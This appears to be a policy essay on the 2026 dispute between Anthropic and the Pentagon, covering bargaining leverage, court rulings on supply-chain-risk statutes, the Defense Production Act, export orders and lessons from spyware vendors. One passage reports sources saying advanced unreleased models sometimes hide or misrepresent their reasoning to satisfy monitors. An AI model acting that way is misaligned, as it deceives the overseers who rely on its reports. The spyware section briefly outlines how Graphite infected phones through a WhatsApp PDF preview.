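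It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael said the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and that Grok was much faster than either. If he is right, Anthropic had lost the lead that gave it leverage for this kind of work. But the users were probably comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an old version of Claude, because the Pentagon had been removing Anthropic's products since March. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). But Palantir is a military contractor that had to carry out the change, so he had little reason to complain in public.

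One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their inbox, so the comparison is not strong evidence that the Pentagon lost a better product. A customer that deploys models this badly gains little from having the best one, which weakens the best supplier's bargaining position.

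Michael also said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the armed forces would have been stuck with that model if it had fallen behind.

### Why agencies wanted Mythos

Mythos Preview resembles the new model worth 120 in the example. Anthropic announced it less than six weeks after Trump had told every agency to stop using the company's technology. On 17 April, Amodei discussed possible collaboration on it with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was drawing up procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier.

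In June, agencies were still asking for Mythos while the White House gave them no guidance on using it, according to *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

The California court had suspended the president's directive on 26 March, and the government did not seek an emergency stay of that order, so the agencies were not simply defying him. The National Security Agency is a more surprising customer, because it is part of the Pentagon, whose separate designation against Anthropic was still in force.

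The demand for Mythos is good evidence that a large enough lead brings customers back, but weaker evidence that they will accept unwelcome conditions. An agency that wants to find flaws in its own software doesn't need autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, so Anthropic's two restrictions hardly affect it. In the example, a government that didn't mind the condition would return for any new model worth more than 105. The Pentagon's leaders, who objected to the restrictions, continued replacing Claude throughout the spring and summer.

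Officials also disagreed with each other. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic". The next day Michael wrote that the company was still a supply-chain risk (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A supplier can use such divisions, because a department that shuts it out does less damage if other departments keep buying. This is one reason an order to the whole government was a much stronger threat than the loss of a Pentagon agreement. But Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked", which suggests that the company had made concessions.

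### Rivals, open-weight models and prices

Michael said the leading AI company changes every month, "maybe every week". That may be an exaggeration, but a lead gives a company little bargaining power if a rival will match it before contract negotiations end.

A government can also run several models side by side, which makes it easier to leave a supplier and to return later. If this cut the switching cost in the example from 15 to 3, the government would refuse any condition that cost more than 13. But the former supplier could also return more easily, because its new model would need to be worth only 105 instead of 117. A supplier's leverage then depends almost entirely on its current lead rather than on how deeply its product is embedded. The Pentagon has adopted this approach but excluded Anthropic, so it benefits less whenever Anthropic has the best model.

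A government can also download an open-weight model and run it itself, in which case the maker can't enforce conditions by cutting off access. How much bargaining power this gives the government depends on how good the models are.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful test of the companies' bargaining position. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, describes a joint assessment of the model by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

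Kimi K3 did better on the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. It finished in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer might have seen a smaller gap.

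An open-weight model of this quality limits how much a supplier can demand, but the supplier can still demand a lot for cyber work. It can demand even more from the Pentagon, which would object on security grounds to running a Chinese model on classified systems.

Falling prices help buyers less when they need the most capable model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier, and that a full attempt cost only about £65. At that price, a defence ministry has no reason to choose a worse model to save money. Cheap models matter more for routine work such as summarising reports, where several suppliers may be good enough and each has little bargaining power.

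The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That could leave fewer companies able to compete for the lead, even as older capabilities become almost free.

### Unreleased models

So far the example has assumed that the government knows what the best model is worth. It often doesn't, because the best models may be ones that nobody outside the company has used.

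More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Outsiders have seen some of what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. But a general can learn little from a mathematical proof about how well the same model would plan a military campaign.

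Suppose the government in the example has switched to the rival, and its former supplier says it has a much better model in the laboratory. The government thinks the model is equally likely to be worth 100 or 120. On average, returning would give it 110 − 12 − 15 = 83, so it stays with the rival at 90. If the model is worth 120, both sides have missed a deal that would have left the government with 93. The company can't convince the government just by saying its model is better, because a company with a worse model would make the same claim.

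An independent test could fix this problem. A government institute that tries the model can tell officials whether it is worth 100 or 120, and they can then decide whether to accept the condition. Testing therefore helps a company whose model really is better and hurts one that is bluffing. A buyer could normally take a refusal to be tested as a sign of weakness, but an AI company might have other reasons to refuse, such as fear that officials will restrict a model once they know how powerful it is. The June order to suspend Mythos 5 made that fear reasonable.

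Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Both an institute testing such a model and the company that built it might therefore misjudge it.

A model that its maker can't control is also less valuable to an army. The sources said that the companies had struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to release, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Holding back weakens a company's bargaining position, because rivals can catch up while it makes a model safe.

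Some people want the most powerful models to stay inside the companies, which would sell only narrower products based on them. A government can keep using an installed copy of Claude after falling out with Anthropic, but it would have no copy of the model to keep if the model never left the company. It might then depend on the company more than the Pentagon ever depended on Claude.

### States without a leading lab

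The Pentagon could replace Claude with models from three other American companies. Most governments have no leading AI company of their own, so their bargaining position is much weaker.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. Governments elsewhere have to bargain with foreign companies, whose home governments can overrule any deal. After a US order in June, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Indian developers lost access overnight.

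The invented example can be extended to show how much more leverage Washington could have over a small country than an American company would. Suppose the country uses the best American model, worth 100, and could switch to another American model worth 90 or an open-weight model worth 60, losing 15 in either switch. If the first company demands a condition, the country can threaten to go to the second, so it would accept a loss of up to 25, the same as the government in the original example. But if Washington makes a demand and can cut off both American models, the country's best alternative is the open-weight model, which is worth 45 after the switch, so it would accept a loss of up to 55.

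A small country also has less to threaten a large AI company with. Losing that country's contracts would hardly hurt the company, and the country can't order the company's other customers to leave. The Pentagon could threaten billions of dollars of Anthropic's revenue because so many of Anthropic's customers also did business with the US government.

In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the American researchers Clancy and Naugle compare relying on foreign AI to buying foreign fighter aircraft. A country that can't design and build its own will always rely on a foreign partner. They propose measuring AI sovereignty partly by the share of leading models available in a country that the country produced itself. For most countries, that share would be zero or close to it.

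Woodward and Rogoyski don't think that most countries can fix this by training leading models of their own, because the cost is too high and keeps growing. They recommend cheaper measures instead:

- Countries can negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee from a company alone would be worth little against an order from Washington, so the American government would probably have to give it too.
- They can run models on computers at home. This protects them from a sudden loss of service if they have their own copy of the model, but not from falling behind when a new one appears.
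- They can keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback. In the example, this means paying the switching cost of 15 in advance. The country would then resist any demand from Washington that cost more than 40, instead of 55.
- They can share the cost of AI development with their neighbours.

The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so a country that adopts them to prepare for an American cut-off may end up relying on China for its next model. European countries could also turn to the French company Mistral, which has been building models for defence.

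The danger is also smaller today than the June cut-off might suggest. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a country can fix without the best AI model. Each fix reduces how much it loses when somebody cuts off its access. But Woodward and Rogoyski expect countries without leading models of their own to become more exposed as the models improve.

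## What governments can force companies to do

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually only take its business elsewhere, but a government can also use the law against the supplier. In 2026 the Trump administration excluded Anthropic from Pentagon procurement, told every federal agency to stop using Claude, threatened to compel the company to supply it, and made the company suspend its two most advanced models. Of these measures, only compulsion would have given the Pentagon Claude on its own terms, and the administration did not carry out that threat.

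### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth based the March designation on two statutes. Both let him shut a supplier out of sensitive computer systems, and they share much of their wording. The few differences largely explain why one court ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that the global trade in information technology had exposed the Pentagon to attack. A supplier might ship counterfeit parts or hide malicious code in a product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites Pentagon instructions from 2012 that attribute the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies.

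| | 2010 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the secretary must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no milder measure is reasonably available | The same |
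| Advance notice to the supplier | The law itself requires none | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

The last row is the reason Anthropic had to fight the same designation in two places.

Judge Rita Lin in California ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March. This temporary order, which holds until the court decides the case, suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's post on X and the designation under the 2010 law. The Pentagon could still drop Claude or hire other suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

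On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not try to answer them, weighing only Anthropic's financial losses against the needs of a military at war. They noted that Anthropic's refusal might even have helped its business, since Amodei had told staff that its app was now second in the App Store. The order is therefore poor evidence about who was right on the law, though people often compare it with Lin's injunction as if the two courts had already disagreed.

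The two courts later reached opposite results. Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

### Whether an open refusal is sabotage

Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not permit. Lin held that this had nothing to do with the 2010 law, which Congress aimed at hacks and other covert acts. In her view, asking awkward questions or being stubborn about a contract does not make a supplier a potential adversary of the United States.

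The government argued that a supplier this hostile might commit sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found no explanation for this inference. The negotiations had been polite for months, and the Pentagon did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's technology had found anything malicious. The government's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March, Emil Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

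The Pentagon had also skipped steps that were supposed to stop a secretary from misusing the power:

- Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.
- Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none of them discussed any.

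Since the Pentagon had also written its justification after Hegseth announced the result, Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext.

The D.C. Circuit had a different definition to apply. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took the meaning of the crucial verbs from the dictionary. To "manipulate" something is to skilfully arrange, operate or control it, and to "deny" something is to decline to grant or allow it. With those meanings, the argument is short:

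1. The 2018 law covers any person, so it covers Anthropic.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and in doing so it controls the product's design.
3. When Claude refuses a task, it declines to allow a use that the customer wants.
4. Anthropic therefore poses a risk of the kind the law describes, whatever its motives.

Judge Katsas, who wrote the opinion, held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes him. He did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

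Anthropic's best technical argument was that it cannot access a model the Pentagon has already installed. That addressed Michael's original fear of a remote shutdown, but not Judge Katsas's concern about the next model. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", he wrote, and Anthropic shapes every new version through training. The D.C. Circuit added that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

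This argument is much better than the one in Michael's memorandum, but it applies to every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than rival models. Anthropic differed from the other developers by refusing to sign the clause.

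Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the definition. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She interpreted it in light of those other terms, as judges often do with a general word that follows specific ones. On her reading, the law covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the legislative history, which concerns "nefarious actors", and concluded that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

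The wording gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where it had written "an adversary" eight years before. If Congress had wanted to cover only enemies, it would probably have kept the older phrase. But "any person" only settles who can pose a risk, and the judges disagree about what that person has to do to pose one.

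The majority's definition also covers a lot of ordinary business. Suppose a company sells an agency a mapping program with a licence for fifty users, and the program blocks the fifty-first. The company has designed its product to refuse a use, which meets the definition. Nobody thinks this endangers the country, and a secretary who excluded the company would still have to find that doing so was necessary for national security. But courts defer heavily to officials on that finding. If the definition excludes almost nothing, a supplier's protection depends mostly on the judgement of the official it is in dispute with.

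CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thinks the ruling could let the government use a law meant to protect against foreign spies to coerce companies. Its members sell to the government, so they have an interest in limiting the law, but CCIA's description matches how Hegseth used the threat in February.

The two courts also disagreed about milder measures. Lin thought the Pentagon could have removed Claude through normal procurement, since ordinary rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break". Examining every use of Claude by the Pentagon's main contractors instead would have been slow and expensive.

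The courts do not contradict each other on the definition. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, which it considered narrower. A supplier that is not an adversary under that law can still be a risk under the other statute. This is a problem for suppliers because the government can choose which statute to use and now has little reason to choose the narrower one.

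### Whether the government punished speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech, even through an action that would be lawful if taken for another reason. The two courts' rulings are harder to reconcile on this issue because the same constitutional rule applies in both courts.

Lin found that Anthropic's speech was protected, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for them. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had kept quiet, not just that it could have.

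In her view, it failed because the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and first mentioned a supply-chain risk only after newspapers reported the dispute. Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility in the press as a factor that raised the risk.

Government lawyers argued that talk about a contract isn't protected speech. Lin replied that the contract raised a matter of great public concern, namely what limits should apply to the state's use of AI. She also asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not say yes or no.

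The government has more freedom when it acts as a customer. Courts then weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in getting its work done, much as they do with public employees. Lin thought this more lenient test did not apply, since a customer doesn't order others to stop trading with a supplier. She said Anthropic would win even under that test.

The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is protected. But in the court's view, the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term "that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation.

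The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a poor explanation for either, but it explains quite well the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which was all the D.C. Circuit was reviewing. The courts also had different speech in mind. The D.C. Circuit was describing Anthropic's general campaign for AI regulation, which the Pentagon had tolerated for years, while Lin was describing its public criticism of the Pentagon's demands in February, which Michael complained about in the memorandum behind both designations. Her account of the speech fits the documents better, though Hegseth might well have excluded Anthropic even if it had stayed silent.

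Critics of Lin's judgment think she gave too little weight to the military's needs as a customer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". He objects that Lin discounts the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying from the supplier, which Lin's order allowed the Pentagon to do.

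### Notice before the decision

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually entitles people to hear the case against them before the government takes something away. Anthropic learned of its designation from social media and a letter that gave no reasons.

This right applies only when the government both harms a reputation and takes away a legal benefit. Lin cited a 1971 Supreme Court case about a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and forbade anyone to sell them alcohol. Posting brought both disgrace and a legal restriction, and Lin found the same combination here because Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. She also relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in a case where the Pentagon had labelled a company called Hesai a "Chinese military company" without first showing it the evidence.

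In an emergency, the government can act first and explain later, for example when a terrorist group might move its money. Lin saw no emergency here, because the Pentagon planned to keep using the supposedly dangerous product for up to six months. She also thought an earlier hearing would have been useful, because the company could have taken an afternoon to correct Michael's mistake about interference during a battle.

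The 2018 law requires advance notice but lets a secretary delay it for urgent national-security reasons. Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no good reason to delay. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit held that any mistake was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The court reasoned that Anthropic, having lost that challenge, could not show that an earlier one would have helped. The court also rejected the constitutional claim because the need to move quickly justified holding a hearing after the exclusion.

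This reasoning makes it easy for a secretary to skip the hearing. Hegseth said publicly in February that "This decision is final", and an official who has said that is unlikely to reverse himself in June. Advance notice is meant to reach an official before he commits himself. If his later refusal to change his mind proves that the lack of notice did no harm, the requirement does little to constrain the officials for whom it is most needed.

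### What the rulings left in force

Lin set aside the designation under the 2010 law and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. She also ruled against the agencies that had carried out the president's directive. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order but had refused to agree to an injunction against it.

The order had already done damage by then. Law firms were advising contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have enforced the order quietly by giving no more work to companies that ignored it. A threat with no legal basis can be effective until a court stops it, which took four weeks in this case.

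Anthropic lost in Washington, so the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in place. The company can't sell to the Pentagon, and contractors can't use it as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. They can still use Claude for their other customers, as the D.C. Circuit noted in April. Together, the two rulings come close to what many of the Pentagon's sympathisers recommended in February, which was to let it refuse to deal with Anthropic but not destroy the company's other business.

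Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which all the D.C. Circuit's active judges would reconsider the panel's decision. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the panel relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, but a rehearing is more likely than usual because the panel was divided and the statute is untested.

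Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal in the California case. The government's earlier appeal against the March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the ruling from Washington.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The government needs a different law to get a product from an unwilling supplier than to exclude one. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation, so no court has ruled on whether using the Act would have worked.

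Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its central provision lets the president require a company to accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill them before anyone else's. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A person who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A leading AI company could easily pay the fine, but the risk of prison might deter its executives.

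Presidents have used the Defense Production Act for more than weapons. In March 2020 President Trump invoked it to make General Motors build ventilators, which the company had not made before the pandemic but was already preparing to make with a partner. In 2023 President Biden used a different part of the act, on gathering information about industry, to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. His order, which Trump later rescinded, did not require anyone to supply a model.

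How far the act would reach in a dispute like Anthropic's depends on what the government orders.

The government could require Anthropic to supply an existing model to the Pentagon, on existing terms, before serving its commercial customers. This is close to what Congress intended, and it might matter if computing power ran short. But Anthropic was already willing to supply Claude on those terms.

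Hegseth wanted the same model without the restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier can reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic could say that its usage restrictions are such terms. The regulations also forbid a supplier to treat priority orders worse than comparable ordinary ones, but the Pentagon's terms were looser than other customers'. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate products on whatever conditions he thinks necessary, and that the executive branch wrote the regulations and can rewrite them. Both readings are plausible. The government's case is stronger here than it would be for a new product, because the restrictions on Claude Gov exist only in a contract and Anthropic would not have to change the model.

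If Claude itself refused a task, the Pentagon would need Anthropic to retrain it, which would mean building a model Anthropic doesn't sell. The Defense Production Act's regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. The General Motors case shows that a president can still get such an order filled when the company is willing, but a company that fought back would have a good argument. It could also claim that a model's behaviour is expression, as the free-speech group FIRE does, and that the government cannot dictate it. The act also gives the president no way to stop Anthropic's researchers from resigning, because Congress excluded employment contracts from the priority power.

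Even an unused threat can hurt the government later. Lin cited Hegseth's as evidence that he did not really consider Anthropic dangerous.

### The limit on presidential power

If the act doesn't reach far enough, the president might try to proceed without it. President Truman did this during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three, holding that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

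The Defense Production Act was already law when Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, and one part of it let the government take property under certain conditions. Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met them and complained that the procedure was too slow for the crisis, but the Supreme Court was not persuaded. Congress let that part of the act lapse in 1953, so a president who wanted to take over an AI model today would have even less to rely on than Truman did.

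Justice Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual guide to presidential power. He thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the action defies Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. An order to deliver an existing model under the Defense Production Act would fall in the strongest category if a court accepted the government's reading of the Act. An order to retrain a model would fall in the uncertain category at best.

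*Youngstown* offers much less protection to a company that the government refuses to deal with. Anthropic relied on it to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using Claude. Lin rejected this claim, the only one of Anthropic's theories that failed entirely. Anthropic had to show that the president clearly exceeded any constitutional authority of his own, and its passing references to procurement statutes were not enough. The ban lost in court because it punished speech and gave no notice. If Trump had quietly told agencies to prefer other suppliers, and had said nothing about a "radical left" company, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

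### The June export order

In June the administration used an export order to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No procurement law would have allowed the administration to do this.

Export controls let the government forbid a company to supply sensitive technology to foreigners without a licence. In principle, they don't restrict American customers, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, so parts of the National Security Agency lost access along with foreign businesses and allied governments. American export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that serves thousands of organisations over a network can't easily check every user's nationality, which may be why Anthropic switched the models off altogether.

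On 26 June the government partly lifted the suspension, allowing release to the more than 100 American organisations it considered trusted. By the autumn Anthropic was again offering its cyber models to vetted security teams. Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department administers most export controls, said in September that Anthropic had "done what we asked". He may have been referring to the June order. If so, the government got concessions from the company in a few months, which the Pentagon's designation never achieved.

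The order was powerful because an export order can stop all sales of a model overnight. The designation, at its widest, would have lost Anthropic only its government customers and those who also worked for the military. Courts also offer less protection against export orders. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export-control statute from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a company can't easily argue, as Anthropic did before Lin, that officials acted arbitrarily. It can still bring constitutional claims, but these are harder to win when the order concerns a product's dangers and doesn't insult the company.

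The order is also a clumsy way to obtain a model, since having Mythos switched off does not help a government that wants it for its own spies. It makes more sense as an attempt to control who else could use the model, and that worked. In April Washington could only object to Anthropic's choice of customers, but by late June it was approving them itself.

### NSPM-11 and models already in use

The government can also try to settle the matter in advance through agencies' purchasing terms. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI in the national-security agencies, addresses the risk of a supplier disabling or altering a model after an agency has deployed it. Michael had expressed this fear in his memorandum three months earlier.

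A presidential memorandum instructs agencies and does not bind private companies. Its requirements bind a company when an agency writes them into a contract and the company signs. A company that objects can still decline to sell, but after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it has to consider what other consequences might follow from refusing.

Anthropic would give up nothing by promising not to interfere with a model on the Pentagon's own systems, because it already has no means of doing so. The promise would matter more when an agency uses a model through the cloud and the supplier controls the service. It would not solve the problem that persuaded the D.C. Circuit in either case. A supplier can leave every deployed model untouched and still train the next one to refuse more, and an agency that wants newer models will eventually have to install it.

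### Which tools can compel supply

Of these tools, only the Defense Production Act directly requires a company to deliver something, and it works best for products that already exist. The designation and the export order take business away, but a company may still comply if it fears them enough. The D.C. Circuit has made the designation more frightening by removing the need to show bad intent. A small firm that depends on Pentagon contracts would probably sign any clause it was offered. Anthropic, which earned most of its revenue outside the Pentagon, refused despite the threat.

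For that reason, the export order is probably the government's most effective way to pressure a large commercial developer. It is also the hardest to target precisely, as the NSA found. If a government used it to win a dispute over contract terms, with no real concern about foreign access, the company would have a better case in court.

A government can force a company to hand over what it already has, at least for a time, but none of these laws gives officials a reliable way to make the company build its next model or make that model behave as they wish. A model loses much of its military value within a year or so, and after that the government again needs researchers willing to work for it.

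## What spyware vendors show

Private companies were selling governments powerful surveillance software, with conditions attached, long before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Commercial spyware vendors also promised that their customers would not use it on the wrong people, and there is now about a decade of evidence on how well such promises work.

### What the software does and who buys it

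Spyware is a program that someone secretly installs on another person's phone. Apps such as WhatsApp encrypt messages while they travel between phones, so an agency that taps the network can't read them. Spyware copies the messages from the phone, where they are readable. It usually gets in by exploiting a flaw in the phone's software or in an app.

Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon, could infect a phone without any mistake by its owner. Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee, COPASIR, describes the method in its *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware « Graphite » da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025). The operator added the target's number to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file. The phone automatically generated a preview of the file, and this ran hidden code in the PDF that installed the spyware.

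A few large intelligence agencies can build such tools, but most governments have to buy them. Police forces and spies use them against drug networks and terrorist groups, whose members use encrypted apps. Governments sometimes buy them for allies. According to a news report reposted in *What we like*, the CIA bought Pegasus, the best-known spyware, for the government of Djibouti during Trump's first term.

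Spyware buyers have plenty of choice. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, including investors and suppliers as well as vendors. *More on NSO Group and Cytrox* (Schneier, 2021) describes an Egyptian whose phone was hacked with products from two rival vendors, according to Citizen Lab, a research laboratory at the University of Toronto. A customer that loses one supplier can therefore often find another, perhaps through a reseller. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls the secrecy around such middlemen a gap in current policy.

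### NSO Group and its export licences

NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, says it sells only to government intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Its contracts limit their use of Pegasus to investigating serious crime and terrorism. It also needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry for each export, so in principle a foreign agency has to satisfy both the company and the Israeli state.

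Many customers broke the rules anyway. In 2021 an international group of journalists reported that governments had targeted dozens of European activists, politicians and reporters with Pegasus. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the Polish opposition's election campaign. He told Rijtano (2026), in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*, that the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television aired altered versions of them. Poland's anti-corruption bureau had requested the surveillance.

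Israel had its own reasons for approving or refusing sales. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexico and Panama moved closer to Israel's position in United Nations votes after they obtained Pegasus. It also reported that the defence ministry declined to renew Saudi Arabia's licence in 2020 because of abuses, but reversed its decision after the Saudi crown prince called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Without a licence, NSO could not maintain the Saudi system. Israel also refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus, reportedly to avoid angering Russia.

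The licences gave Israel strong control over NSO, but Israel used that control mainly for its foreign policy and only secondarily to protect the people whose phones NSO's customers hacked. State control of a vendor does not necessarily produce democratic oversight, because Polish voters had no say in Israeli export policy and Israelis had little reason to care about a Polish election.

Court documents unsealed in 2024 showed that NSO had cut off ten customers for abuse. Schneier's *NSO Group’s Pegasus Spyware Used Against US State Department Officials* reports that in late 2021, after someone used Pegasus against nine US State Department employees, NSO said it had cancelled the relevant customers' access. But NSO made that statement in response to questions from Reuters, and it said it had no indication that anyone had used its tools. Its contract terms had some effect once outsiders found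 an abuse, but they did not reveal this one.

### What the United States did to NSO

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against officials, journalists and activists. American companies then needed a licence to supply NSO with technology, which the department would normally refuse. The listing also deterred lenders and buyers. The American defence contractor L3Harris discussed buying NSO's technology in 2022 but gave up after the White House objected.

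In March 2023, President Biden signed an executive order barring American agencies from using commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the United States, or that foreign governments were likely to misuse, for example against dissidents. Officials assessing a vendor had to consider whether it had cancelled contracts with customers that created these risks. This gave vendors that wanted American business a financial reason to drop abusive customers.

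The order did not ban all commercial spyware. While officials were drafting it, the White House let the Drug Enforcement Administration keep using Graphite against drug cartels, according to the report in *What we like*.

Paragon had already learned from NSO's troubles. It took advice from prominent Americans and raised money from US investors, according to an article reposted by Packet Storm. It also asked for a list of allies that could use Graphite without US objection. Schneier's *Paragon Solutions Spyware* notes that people familiar with the matter put the number at 35, mostly in the European Union. Israel still had to license Paragon's exports, but the company was now also planning its business around American approval.

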